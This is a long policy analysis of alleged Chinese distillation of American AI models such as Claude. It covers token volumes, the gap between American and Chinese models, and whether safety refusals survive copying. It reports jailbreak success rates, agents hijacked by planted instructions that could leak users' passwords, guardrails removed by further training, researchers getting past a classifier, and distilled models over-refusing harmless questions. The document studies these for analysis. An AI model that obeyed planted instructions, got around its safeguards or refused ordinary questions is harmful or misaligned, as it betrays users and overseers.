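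**Chains of thought** show a student model how to reach an answer as well as what the answer is. American companies now hide most of this reasoning, so copiers try to reconstruct it. Anthropic found DeepSeek asking Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. The result is plausible and can be good training material, even though it may differ from the model's original reasoning. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* describes research in which a model learned to reconstruct reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary. Student models trained on these reconstructions improved greatly.

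Hidden reasoning is also less of an obstacle to copying in programming. When Claude works on a customer's code, the tools that edit files and run tests are usually on the customer's machine, so the customer sees every action Claude takes. A customer who wants to copy Claude can run the finished code, keep the attempts that pass the tests and train a model on those without seeing the reasoning.

**Data cleaning** uses the teacher to remove duplicates, errors and junk from data the developer already has. The student's training data may not include a single sentence the teacher wrote. Lambert thinks most distillation is roughly of this kind, with developers using many tokens to get a few good ones. He considers it fairly benign, and many models can do it.

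**Grading** means having the teacher model score the student model's attempts during reinforcement learning. Anthropic saw DeepSeek give Claude scoring rubrics for this purpose, but Lambert doubts that Claude was grading a full training run. DeepSeek used Claude through many accounts, which would make such a run hard to manage, and he thinks a top model like Fable would be too expensive. He believes DeepSeek was more likely running a small experiment.

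### A small example from Shanghai

*O1 Replication Journey* (Huang, Zou and colleagues, 2024), the Shanghai Jiao Tong University study that Reuters mentioned, is useful because it reports scores. It describes two easily confused experiments that used answers from OpenAI's o1 family of reasoning models.

In the better-known experiment, the researchers trained an Alibaba mathematics model on tens of thousands of long worked solutions. It then solved 13 of 30 problems from a difficult American school competition, while o1-preview, an early version of o1, solved 12. The paper's subtitle describes this as "surpassing" o1-preview.

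A difference of one problem in 30 means very little. The teacher model was o1-mini, which solved 21 problems, rather than o1-preview. *Scaling of Search and Learning* (2024), a review of attempts to reproduce o1, points out that the result doesn't show that the student outperformed its teacher. The comparison also omits the Alibaba model's score before it trained on the copied solutions, so it can't show how much they helped.

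The other experiment allows a before-and-after comparison. The researchers picked about 5,000 answers in which the teacher reflected on its own reasoning and had GPT-4o mini translate them into Chinese, which gave them 10,750 examples in the two languages. They then fine-tuned Alibaba's general-purpose Qwen2.5-72B on these examples.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| General questions (Auto-J) | 81.6 | 88.0 |
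| General questions (LIMA) | 77.2 | 87.2 |
| Resisting a user's false suggestions, in Chinese | 89.7 | 92.7 |
| Factual questions (SimpleQA) | 10.6 | 10.4 |
| Factual questions (Chinese SimpleQA) | 47.1 | 45.8 |
| Factual questions (ChineseFactEval) | 69.1 | 62.7 |

The student scored 6 to 10 points higher on general questions even though all its new training material was mathematics. It apparently learned to work through questions carefully, which helps in almost any subject. It learned no new facts, and it did clearly worse on one test.

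These are large gains for so little data, but the student model had much room to improve. It was an ordinary chatbot model without o1's long reasoning, and o1 had come out only two months earlier. A developer that already trains its own reasoning models would presumably gain less from another 5,000 answers.

### How much the accused companies collected

The companies that Anthropic accused in February 2026 worked on a much larger scale, with over 16 million Claude exchanges in total. MiniMax mostly wanted Claude's skill at programming and using tools. Moonshot was also interested in data analysis, computer vision and agents that operate a computer, and later tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning.

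The number of exchanges doesn't show how much text the companies got, because an exchange can be a short answer or a long piece of code. Lambert estimates that Moonshot and MiniMax got 150 to 400 billion tokens, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. That length is a guess, because Anthropic's announcement doesn't include the length of the exchanges.

For comparison, DeepSeek fine-tuned its R1 reasoning model on about 800,000 examples. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* (2025) assumed 8,000 tokens per example, for a total of 6.4 billion tokens. The examples averaged about 5,400 tokens, so the true total was nearer 4.3 billion, but others have used the 6.4 billion figure.

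| Developer | Exchanges | Tokens, on Lambert's assumption | Compared with 6.4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 1.5 to 3.8 billion | 0.2 to 0.6 times |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 34 to 85 billion | 5 to 13 times |
| MiniMax | 13 million | 130 to 325 billion | 20 to 51 times |

CNAS writes that even if the three companies divided the tokens among themselves, the volume would exceed R1's fine-tuning set "by orders of magnitude", which should mean at least a hundredfold. An equal split of Lambert's total would give each company 50 to 133 billion tokens, or 8 to 21 times the size of R1's set. Even the undivided total is only 23 to 63 times the size of the set, or 35 to 93 times if the set was really 4.3 billion tokens.

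Dividing the exchanges equally is also misleading because DeepSeek took less than 1 percent of them. It collected less text from Claude than it had used to fine-tune R1, while MiniMax collected far more.

Another problem with the comparison is that R1's set had already been filtered. DeepSeek sampled several answers to each reasoning question and kept only the correct ones. The Claude figure is a raw total, and if Lambert is right about how developers use these tokens, most would never have ended up in a training set. But Anthropic could count only what it detected on its own service. CNAS notes that Google found a single campaign of over 100,000 prompts aimed at chains of thought, which would add 1 to 2.5 billion tokens on Lambert's assumption.

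Anthropic's later figures are much larger. *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic told US senators in June that Alibaba had run nearly 29 million exchanges through 25,000 fake accounts since April. By September, Anthropic had counted over 151 million exchanges by Alibaba between May and July. Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026) adds that these came from more than 3,500 accounts, which all used the same fixed prompt to draw out Claude's chain of thought. The two periods overlap, so the counts shouldn't be added.

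If Lambert's assumption held for this campaign too, Alibaba would have collected 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens. DeepSeek used 14.8 trillion tokens to pre-train V3, the model it built R1 from. So Alibaba's collection could be large enough to matter in pre-training as well as fine-tuning, although nobody outside the companies knows how long the exchanges were or what Alibaba kept.

Lambert's word "negligible" is also out of date. He was writing in February about 150,000 exchanges, and DeepSeek had 12 million in two weeks of July. The July exchanges may be a different kind of material, though, because by then DeepSeek was passing some of its own customers' requests to Claude.

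Training a student model on more text from a teacher model doesn't reliably make it better. Lambert says researchers have often found that a certain teacher's answers unexpectedly make the student worse. Teams building the best fully open reasoning datasets have struggled to switch to the strongest models as teachers, and a smaller, surprising model often works best. Chinese companies have to do their own research to work out which answers help.

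### Why outsiders can't isolate the effect

The obvious test is to train the same model twice, with and without the copied data. This would be expensive, since such training runs may cost over $1 billion by 2027. CNAS adds that outsiders would need the Chinese developer's base model, its private training data and the answers it collected, which are scattered across several American services.

The result might not hold for long either. CNAS expects that using an American model to grade problems has a very different effect when the problems take 10,000 tokens to solve than when they take 10 million.

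Chinese models are closer to American ones on science and programming tests than on abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI. This could be because Chinese developers copied the skills that are easiest to extract from American models, or because they put their limited resources into skills that customers pay for. CNAS admits that outsiders can't tell these explanations apart.

CNAS therefore relies partly on the companies' behaviour, arguing that it would be "a remarkable strategic error" for competent firms in a ruthless market to copy on this scale without benefiting. This is a good argument that they gain something, but a weak one that they gain a lot. Copying is as cheap as Wildeford and Bearman say, so a company would do it even for a small benefit.

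In limited work cited by CNAS, Epoch AI measured publicly available distilled models and found that distillation meaningfully improved their performance on specific benchmarks. This work and the Shanghai study show that distillation works, but neither helps much in estimating what it adds for a company like Moonshot, which also does extensive reinforcement learning and designs its own architectures.

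A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. But two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations said it was only one factor, along with advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

American companies have recently made their models harder to copy, which may show how much copying matters. If it was very important, Chinese developers should fall further behind over the next few model releases. But the US government tightened the rules on renting advanced chips at about the same time, so it would be hard to tell which change had widened the gap.

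### How far behind Chinese models are

The usual way to measure the gap is to find how long ago an American model did as well as the best Chinese model does now. Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks into one index, finds that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months since 2023. The gap has ranged from four to 14 months, and every model at the frontier in that time has been American.

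Most other estimates are similar. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts the gap at six and a half months for late 2026. According to NDTV's *US Alleges China's Moonshot Used Anthropic To Build Powerful AI*, Britain's AI Security Institute compared open-weight Chinese models with closed ones and estimated a gap of four to seven months in mid-2026, down from six to ten for most of 2025.

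In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-run China Daily, put the difference in performance at around 3 percent, the lowest on record. This sounds very different from the other estimates but doesn't necessarily contradict them, because a few points on a test can take months of work to gain. The percentage also depends heavily on the test. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that by late November the best American model had 65 points on Artificial Analysis' index and the best Chinese one, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47. Artificial Analysis had recently changed its tests in ways that hurt the Chinese models, but the Western companies had also improved a lot. Tom's Hardware thinks the gap could grow to nine months if copying becomes harder.

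All these estimates use public release dates. ChinaTalk adds about two months to the American lead because Anthropic and OpenAI often wait months to release their strongest models, while Chinese developers tend to release theirs quickly.

Measuring what copying contributes also requires an estimate of what the gap would be without it. Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security policy, gave one in *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*, a Freeman Spogli Institute podcast from the summer of 2026. He put the lead over Chinese developers at six to nine months and thought it could be around 18 months without distillation. If so, copying shortens the lead by 9 to 12 months. He didn't explain the 18-month figure. Sasha Baker, his counterpart at OpenAI, guessed that the lead was about six months. She agreed that distillation gives Chinese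 developers "a leg up", but said they would have very capable models without it.

ChinaTalk summarises a more explicit estimate by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. The leading American companies have roughly 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, including what the Chinese companies rent abroad. Based on how models have improved with more computing power in the past, that should put the Americans about 13 months ahead. IFP estimates that distillation cuts that lead by about 6.5 months.

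The benefit of copying can also be expressed as computing power. Sixteen times as much computing power is four doublings, so if every doubling is worth the same amount of time, each is worth a little over three months. Copying would then be worth two doublings, as if the Chinese developers had four times their actual computing power. That would be a huge benefit, but it would still leave them well behind.

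IFP's estimate of 6.5 months may be too high. IFP calibrated it partly on experiments in which DeepSeek trained smaller models on R1's answers. DeepSeek owned R1 and had all its reasoning, and the smaller models were much weaker than R1 to begin with. A company that can't see the reasoning of a rival's model, and whose own model is already nearly as good, would probably gain less from copying it.

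The numbers also fit together a little too well, because 13 months minus 6.5 is almost exactly the observed gap, which leaves no room for a contribution from clever Chinese engineering. If some of the catching up came from DeepSeek's efficiency improvements, or from ideas that Chinese researchers read in American papers, copying must have contributed less than 6.5 months. ChinaTalk and Epoch AI both doubt that cleverer methods explain much of the catching up. Epoch AI also points out that American companies pay much better, which helps them keep talented researchers.

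ChinaTalk thinks Chinese developers do benefit from American work in other ways. They can wait until someone else has shown that a method works, or buy training environments for a fraction of the price a few months after American companies first used them. ChinaTalk calls all of this "drafting", after the way cyclists save energy by riding behind one another. Cutting off a Chinese developer's Claude accounts would stop the copying, but the developer could still buy the cheaper environments and read the research.

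### The dispute over Kimi K3

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and much of the argument about copying has since been about it. Until then, American AI leaders had taken comfort in estimates that China was six to 12 months behind, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). K3 immediately beat the newest American models in one popular ranking and cost 40 percent less than Anthropic's Opus 4.8.

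Kimi K3's results were very uneven. The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code* reports that K3 scored 1,679 in a ranking based on which web page designs people prefer, ahead of Fable 5 at 1,631 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 1,618. On the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of expert mathematics problems, K3 scored only about 39 percent, far behind the leaders. According to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026), K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot itself published, but beat Fable 5 on only 12.

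The British and American governments' *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) concluded that K3 performed significantly below the most recent frontier models with hacking skills. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may be the reason. That would make sense if American models refuse most requests to develop attacks, because a copier would collect few good examples. Moonshot may also just have cared more about web design than about hacking.

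Several researchers criticised Kratsios for publishing no evidence for his accusation that Moonshot had distilled Fable to develop K3 (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*).

The dates support Lambert's view that Fable came too late to explain much of K3. Anthropic released Fable 37 days before Moonshot announced K3, and the US government's June order took it offline for part of that time. DeepSeek's V3, which has about a quarter as many parameters as K3, took around 55 days to pre-train. Moonshot may have more or better chips, but it had probably finished pre-training K3 before Fable came out. If so, Moonshot could have used Fable's answers only in the later stages of training. A pseudonymous commentator quoted by NDTV claimed, without offering proof, that Moonshot was already testing K3 internally by April or May.

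The evidence that K3 learned from Claude in general is better. A screenshot of K3 introducing itself as Claude circulated soon after the release. According to The Insider, a Russian news site, Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, then published a statistical analysis in which K3 identified itself as Claude in a significant share of its answers. Lambert thinks Chinese models do this because they trained on Claude's text, including its reasoning, and picked up common phrases from it.

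The habit doesn't show which Claude model the text came from or how much it helped. Older Claude models are the more likely source, because Anthropic had linked 3.4 million exchanges to Moonshot by February, which left plenty of time to use the answers in K3. Anthropic made that link partly by matching data attached to the requests with the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff.

Kratsios also alleged that Moonshot had acquired servers with GB300 chips, Nvidia's newest, and had used more of them in Thailand. If so, some of K3's quality may have come from good hardware rather than copying.

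The blogger thezvi concluded in *On Kimi K3* that K3 was "somewhat distilled" and at least four months behind the frontier, with a median guess of six. It was closer to the American models in post-training, which refines a model, than in pre-training. Copying could explain this pattern because it mostly helps with post-training, but so could a shortage of chips for pre-training. The blogger also warned that K3's published scores make it look better than it is, because Moonshot ran every test at maximum effort, typically using many more tokens than Fable or GPT-5.6 Sol do in similar tests.

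### What copying can't replace

Newer results suggest that a student model can surpass its teacher, at least in particular skills, though Huang and colleagues thought this was impossible. In *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, Lebovic (2026) tested GLM 5.1, which Z.AI allegedly distilled from Claude Opus 4.6, on ten hacking scenarios. The scenarios were built around flaws that Lebovic's team had found and kept private, including one that could let an attacker take over accounts at a major American bank. GLM 5.1 did better than Opus 4.6.

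Z.AI couldn't have trained its model on these particular flaws, so the result showed more than familiarity with a benchmark. If the allegation about Opus is true, the model must have learned a good deal after the copying, or from other sources. The newer Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 still beat it. Lambert cites an American precedent in which Anthropic's mid-sized model, Sonnet, was for a time better than its largest, Opus, probably because Anthropic had distilled Opus into it so well.

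To overtake its teacher, though, a student model has to practise through reinforcement learning, which uses a lot of computing power. In Epoch AI's reconstruction of R1's training, DeepSeek's main round of reinforcement learning had about 8,000 steps. At each step, the model probably wrote 64 answers to each of around 1,024 questions, averaging 4,000 tokens per answer. Training then made the better answers more likely and the worse ones less likely. The answers come to about 2.1 trillion tokens in total, more than 300 times the 6.4 billion in the later fine-tuning set. Epoch AI took the number of questions and answers from DeepSeek's earlier work, and the real total may be half as large.

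Claude can't write those 2.1 trillion tokens for DeepSeek, because they have to be attempts by the model being trained. Lambert notes that producing these attempts takes most of the compute in reinforcement learning, which developers have done much more of since R1. Copied solutions can reduce the compute needed by giving the model a better start.

The developer also needs a good model to start with. Epoch AI estimates that pre-training V3 took about 2.7 million hours of chip time and cost roughly $5.3 million, whereas fine-tuning R1 on its 800,000 examples cost almost nothing. It concludes that a fairly small amount of reasoning text can teach a strong base model to reason competently, and that most of the difficulty is in building the base model. Copied answers can improve the pre-training data, but the developer still has to do the computation for pre-training.

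Running the finished model also takes chips. Chhabra compares this to stealing a recipe and still needing a kitchen. A few days after launching K3, Moonshot stopped accepting new users because it didn't have enough computing power to serve them, The Insider reported. A ministry or military unit that downloads K3 would have the same problem on a smaller scale, since a model with 2.8 trillion parameters needs a large server even for a few users.

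For some uses, what Chinese models can do may matter more than how many months they trail American ones. Chhabra worries that they will become dangerously capable even if they stay six to nine months behind, because they will keep improving as the American models do. 80,000 Hours expects a Chinese model as good as Claude Mythos within months. If copying speeds up Chinese development by half a year, stopping it would give defenders about six more months to fix their software before the Chinese state has such a model.

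## Whether safety restrictions survive copying

Copying a model is more useful to the Chinese state if the copy answers questions that the original refuses. Anthropic said in February 2026 that it expects illicitly distilled models to lose its safeguards, but it published no test of this at the time. Cheung says only that they may lose them. Researchers have run several relevant experiments, mostly with small models, and government testers have measured how finished Chinese models respond to dangerous requests.

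### How a copy could lose its limits

The safeguards on a provider's server can't transfer to a copy, because they are separate from the model. A Chinese developer could build its own classifiers for its online service, but a downloaded copy of its model wouldn't include them.

A student model could learn its teacher's refusals if its training data included enough of them, but the data usually includes few. For example, a developer that wants its model to program better asks the teacher for programs and keeps only the ones that work, which removes most refusals.

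DeepSeek's smaller models show how easily a developer can leave out safety training, even when copying its own model. According to *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025), DeepSeek gave R1 a round of reinforcement learning that rewarded safe behaviour, using 106,000 prompts labelled safe or unsafe. DeepSeek made the smaller models by fine-tuning Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 examples from R1, and it documented no safety training for them. It appears to have used the same examples to fine-tune R1 before the safety round. If so, they couldn't pass on what R1 learned in that round.

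If a copied model keeps any of the original's refusals, its new owner can remove them. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) warns that people who run an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards, however well it resists prompts designed to bypass them. *Red Lines* (Remler, 2026), a CNAS report on the dangers of Chinese AI, adds that further training can remove even strong guardrails at minimal cost.

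### Before-and-after experiments

The most direct evidence comes from testing the same model before and after it is trained on another model's outputs. *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares Meta's Llama 3.3 70B with the version that DeepSeek distilled from R1. The table gives the share of cases in which each model behaved safely.

| Test | Llama before | Llama after | R1, the teacher |
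|---|---|---|---|
| Requests that break company or government policies | 52.9% | 46.0% | 51.6% |
| Requests for help with cyberattacks | 27.1% | 22.3% | 7.4% |
| Misuse of a tool that runs code | 70.4% | 43.2% | 49.6% |
| Deceptive phishing conversations | 4.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The student became less safe on all four tests. It also did worse than its teacher, R1, on policy violations and code, so copying R1's standards can't fully explain the decline. Zhou and colleagues suspect that the fine-tuning damaged Llama's existing safety training.

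A study from China Unicom, a state-owned telecoms company, had more mixed results. Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts*, tested all six of the models that DeepSeek distilled from R1. Four became worse at recognising risky content and two became better. The largest drop was from 91.6 to 81.9 percent, and the largest gain was from 69.2 to 76.5 percent. When asked risky questions directly, four of the models gave harmful answers less often than before distillation. The other two went from giving none to giving them about 1 percent of the time.

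The Chinese benchmark covers subjects such as discrimination and "violation of values", so a good score is little evidence of whether a model would help with a weapon. The study also shows that the damage can be repaired. After the researchers fine-tuned the models on about 50,000 examples of safe behaviour and step-by-step reasoning, accuracy at recognising risky content rose by an average of almost 11 percentage points, with no significant loss of reasoning ability.

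Some of this damage to safety restrictions probably comes from further training itself, whether or not the model learns from a teacher model. In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) trained small Llama, Gemma and Qwen models on harmless instructions, using a larger model of the same family as the teacher. On one test, the Llama student complied with 40 percent of harmful requests after this training, up from 12 percent before.

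The researchers also trained the students on the same examples without a teacher. They ran two broad safety tests on three models, for six comparisons among students trained in the usual chat format. Distillation did more damage in three, and training without a teacher did more in the other three. The distilled students also learned from the probabilities the teacher assigned to each word, which a company copying Claude through an API can't see.

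In the experiment most like copying from an American company, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) deliberately tried to transfer a model's refusals. For *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, they sent about 28,000 dangerous prompts in ten languages to OpenAI's o1-mini and trained three small models on its safe replies. On a separate test, o1-mini gave unsafe answers 3.1 percent of the time. Training raised the rate from 5.0 to 21.6 percent for the Gemma model and from 5.7 to 8.3 percent for the Qwen model. The Llama model's small increase was not statistically significant.

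Even a student that saw thousands of refusals didn't reliably learn to refuse. The researchers attributed much of this to borderline replies, in which o1-mini discussed a sensitive subject carefully instead of declining. These made up a third of its replies. When the researchers left them out, two of the students became safer than they had been at the start. All three students also got worse at school mathematics, which suggests that the training damaged them more generally.

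Choosing the data carefully helps in other cases too. *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes students that still gave harmful answers after training on safe responses from R1. R1's reasoning in those responses contained risky patterns, such as not considering safety. Removing every example with such a pattern cut the rate of successful attacks on one student from 45 to 21 percent, but left only 6.6 percent of the data. A developer copying a model for its programming skill probably wouldn't discard that much.

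### What a student may inherit

Student models can pick up habits that nobody meant to copy. Kimi K3, for example, sometimes introduces itself as Claude. *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (2026) discusses earlier work in which a teacher model passed hidden traits to a student through data unrelated to those traits. It also points out that evaluations of distilled models usually test their abilities, not whether they inherited safety traits. A Chinese model could therefore have inherited some of Claude's caution without anyone having tested for it.

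A distilled model can also become more restricted in one respect and less in another. In *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026), models distilled from a reasoning teacher refused 32 percent of harmless moral questions, compared with 0.5 percent for ordinary models. They leaked private information about half as often under one kind of attack, but agreed with stereotypes about twice as often when given harmless prompts.

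The White House alleges that the copiers deliberately removed protections. This is consistent with copied models inheriting safety restrictions, because the copiers would have needed to remove protections only if some had survived copying or if they had found refusals in the data they collected.

### Answers the teacher won't give

A student model can't directly copy an answer the teacher model never gave, so blocking dangerous subjects protects against copying as well as ordinary misuse.

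Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for example, are the same underlying model with different safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Mythos 5 can find and exploit software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Only a small group of trusted partners can use it, for defensive work. Fable 5 is on general sale, but its classifiers block requests that would use these skills. Someone who trains a student model on Fable's answers is therefore copying from a model whose answers seldom include the skills it has.

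Anthropic also blocks many requests that are probably harmless, so that a user who gets past a classifier is still some way from getting anything dangerous. It made this safety margin much wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models. Amazon researchers nevertheless got Fable to identify software flaws. That discovery led to the government's June order barring foreigners from both models, which Anthropic then suspended for everyone. After the discovery, Anthropic also added another classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time, though it also stops more harmless programming work.

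Because the restrictions have a wide margin, a developer copying Fable would also miss its answers on neighbouring subjects. Anthropic passes blocked requests to the weaker Opus 4.8, so a developer collecting Fable's answers in bulk would get Opus's answers to many security questions and might see few outright refusals for its own model to learn from.

The Decoder uses this reasoning to suggest that distillation explains Kimi K3's weakness at hacking. K3 scored 32 percent on a test of building attacks from known software flaws, while the leading American models averaged 76 percent. The testers had switched off the American companies' server-side safeguards, so they saw abilities that someone copying the models through the public service mostly couldn't see.

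Other results fit this explanation less well. CAISI found that GLM-5.2, released by Z.AI in June 2026, had about the same overall ability as an American model from December 2025, but about the same hacking ability as Claude Opus 4.6 from February 2026. If blocked answers had held GLM-5.2 back, its hacking would be expected to lag further than its overall ability. Opus 4.6 may have had looser safeguards than Fable, which would weaken this objection. But CAISI also found in 2025 that DeepSeek trailed American models most in hacking and software engineering, and American companies freely sell help with software engineering.

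A student model might also develop some dangerous capabilities even if harmful answers are blocked. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues, 2026) found that training a weaker model on harmless answers from a safeguarded model closed about 40 percent of the gap between the weaker model and an unrestricted frontier one in a dangerous area of chemistry, less than training on harmful answers would have. A developer can also improve the student with its own reinforcement learning, which requires no answers from Claude.

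### Three different weaknesses

CAISI has published the best-known safety tests of Chinese models. Its September 2025 report covered three DeepSeek models and four American ones, and its three main safety findings are easy to confuse.

When CAISI used a common jailbreaking technique to make openly malicious requests, DeepSeek's most secure model, R1-0528, responded to 94 percent of them, compared with 8 percent for the American models tested. CNAS's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* (2026) reports that one DeepSeek model complied with every request for help with hacking and online scams, while comparable American models refused nearly all of them.

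CAICT, a Chinese research institute, tested 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu (now Z.AI) in July 2025 and rated nine of them medium risk, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*.

GLM-5.2 did much better a year later. CAISI gave it 30 hacking requests with a clearly stated malicious purpose, and it refused most of them even when the testers used public jailbreaks. But it refused none of ten longer tasks that involved building attacks on software without an openly malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models, though less often than other Chinese ones. UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks either. It completed a simulated attack on a small company network in one of ten attempts.

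CAISI tested the American models with their server-side safeguards on, as the public gets them, but ran the Chinese models, including GLM-5.2, on its own servers without any added protection. This is a fair comparison of what users get, but it doesn't show how well Claude would refuse without its classifiers. Without knowing that, one can't tell how much of Claude's trained caution a copy has lost.

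CAISI also tested how vulnerable AI agents are to hijacking, in which an outsider plants instructions in material the agent reads, such as an email. An agent that follows them might send the attacker its user's passwords. CAISI found that agents based on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than agents based on American frontier models.

Remler shortens this to the claim that DeepSeek-based agents are "12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions". An agent that follows these instructions has been hijacked and is disobeying its user, so for the PLA this would be a defect, not an escape from safety restrictions. Readers could easily misunderstand the claim as meaning that DeepSeek is 12 times more willing to help a criminal. The figure is also more than a year old and doesn't apply to every Chinese model. None of the public hijacking attacks that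 CAISI tried in 2026 worked on GLM-5.2, although newly designed attacks worked on it sooner than on the American models.

CAISI also measured how often models repeat the Communist Party's claims by asking them 190 questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, in Chinese and in English. According to Remler, the American models scored between 1.4 and 3.6 percent. DeepSeek's R1 reflected party claims in 9.3 percent of its Chinese answers, and R1-0528, released four months later, did so in 25.7 percent.

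Chinese models' trend toward the party line is much less steady than Remler suggests. Remler concludes that they follow it more closely with each new version. But DeepSeek's V3.1, released after R1-0528, scored only 12 percent in Chinese and 5 percent in English, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. CAISI found Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking about as censored as R1-0528 in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English.

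CAISI ran the models on its own machines, so these political limits are in the models' weights. The models are unlikely to have learned them from Claude or GPT, which rarely repeat party claims. Chinese developers evidently know how to train a model to avoid a subject when their government's rules require it. Their models' weaker refusals on hacking and biology may therefore reflect the developers' priorities more than their skill.

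### Whether copying is to blame

CAISI's results don't show that distillation caused these weaknesses, because CAISI compared finished models from different companies, which also differ in training data, methods and safety effort. The before-and-after experiments do show that distillation can weaken refusals, but they used small models whose makers had already trained them to refuse. A company such as Moonshot can do its safety training after distillation, and the China Unicom study suggests that this would repair much of the damage.

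The sharpest falls in refusals happened at companies that haven't been accused of copying. Remler reports that refusals of harmful biology questions fell from 98 to 6 percent across successive versions of Tencent's Hunyuan models, and from 96 to 7 percent across those of ByteDance's Doubao. MiniMax's refusals fell from 34 percent to under 1 percent. Of the three, only MiniMax appears on the lists of alleged copiers that Anthropic and the American security agencies published in September 2026. ByteDance's founder is said to have banned distillation from other companies' models.

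Remler links the falls in refusals to the companies' move to reasoning models. Refusals recovered only after public benchmarks had exposed the problem, which suggests to Remler that developers add safety measures to each model separately and don't carry them forward. This practice would produce weak refusals with or without copying. Tencent and ByteDance could still have copied American models without anyone noticing, or trained on text that came indirectly from them.

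The companies accused of the most copying also don't seem to have the weakest safeguards, which suggests that copying isn't the main cause. TechRepublic's *The Chinese AI Surge* reports jailbreak tests by the company Holistic AI in which MiniMax's M2 resisted every attack, as Claude did, while DeepSeek's model resisted 87 percent and Moonshot's Kimi K2 only 42 percent. In February 2026, Anthropic attributed far more copying, measured by exchanges, to MiniMax than to Moonshot, and the least to DeepSeek. This evidence is weak because some of the copying probably happened after the companies had trained these models. Z.AI's GLM-5.2 fits the same pattern. The American agencies accuse Z.AI of taking billions of tokens from American models, but GLM-5.2 refused biology questions more often than the other Chinese models CAISI tested.

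Anthropic could test its claim fairly cheaply by training one copy of an open-weight Chinese model on Claude's answers and another on similar material from elsewhere, then sending both the same dangerous requests. This would show how copying affects refusals before a developer adds any safety training of its own, but not what Moonshot or Alibaba did afterwards.

### Limits the state can remove by itself

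The Chinese state doesn't need to copy an American model to get one without American restrictions. It can take a Chinese model, whose weights are often public, and train it to do whatever a government office needs. Zhang and colleagues at China Unicom have already retrained the whole R1 family, including the full 671-billion-parameter model, to make it safer, but a military contractor could retrain the same models to weaken their safeguards.

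Cheung notes that the Chinese models researchers distil for public security may have learned from American ones. Copying could therefore make a police or military system more capable, but it would do little to free the state from safety restrictions, because the state could already change how its own models behave.

Losing the restrictions may matter more for people outside China. Remler worries that Russia, Iran, North Korea and criminal groups will use Chinese open-weight models for hacking. A criminal group might lack the skill to retrain a large model, so it would benefit from one that already refuses few requests.

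## Whether companies can keep Chinese users out

Copying a hosted model and using it directly both require an account, so American companies could in principle prevent both by screening customers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all turn away some Chinese users, but they differ on whether to consider a customer's ownership as well as its location.

### Who may buy

OpenAI restricts access mostly by location. In June 2026, its *Supported countries and territories* listed Singapore and Taiwan but not mainland China, Hong Kong or Macau. OpenAI may block or suspend an account if someone uses it or offers it to others outside the listed places.

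Google's rules vary by product. In June, mainland China and Hong Kong were not on its list of supported locations for the Gemini API and AI Studio, its tool for developers. But the page with that list directs people in unlisted places to Vertex AI, Google's cloud service. In *Is Hong Kong workspace account being discriminated for using AI?*, a post on Google's developer forum, a Hong Kong customer, Debbie_Lum, asked why AI Studio didn't work, and the reply also recommended Vertex AI. In March, Google announced that it would open the Gemini web app to everyone in Hong Kong, according to Caixin Global's *Google to Open Gemini to All Users in Hong Kong* (2026).

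In September 2025, Anthropic also banned companies that are more than half Chinese-owned, directly or indirectly, wherever they operate. It excludes any other organisation whose owners put it under the control of a country where Claude isn't available, so it could refuse a company with a smaller Chinese stake if that stake gives control.

A Singaporean company without such owners can buy Claude and have its data stored and processed there, according to Anthropic's *Deploy Claude confidently, wherever you are*. The Decoder reports that the ownership rule also covers companies controlled from Russia, Iran or North Korea, applies to customers who get Claude through a cloud provider, and could cost Anthropic hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue.

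| Company | Mainland China | Hong Kong | Singapore | Chinese-owned companies abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No | No | Yes | No |
| OpenAI | No | No | Yes | Some |
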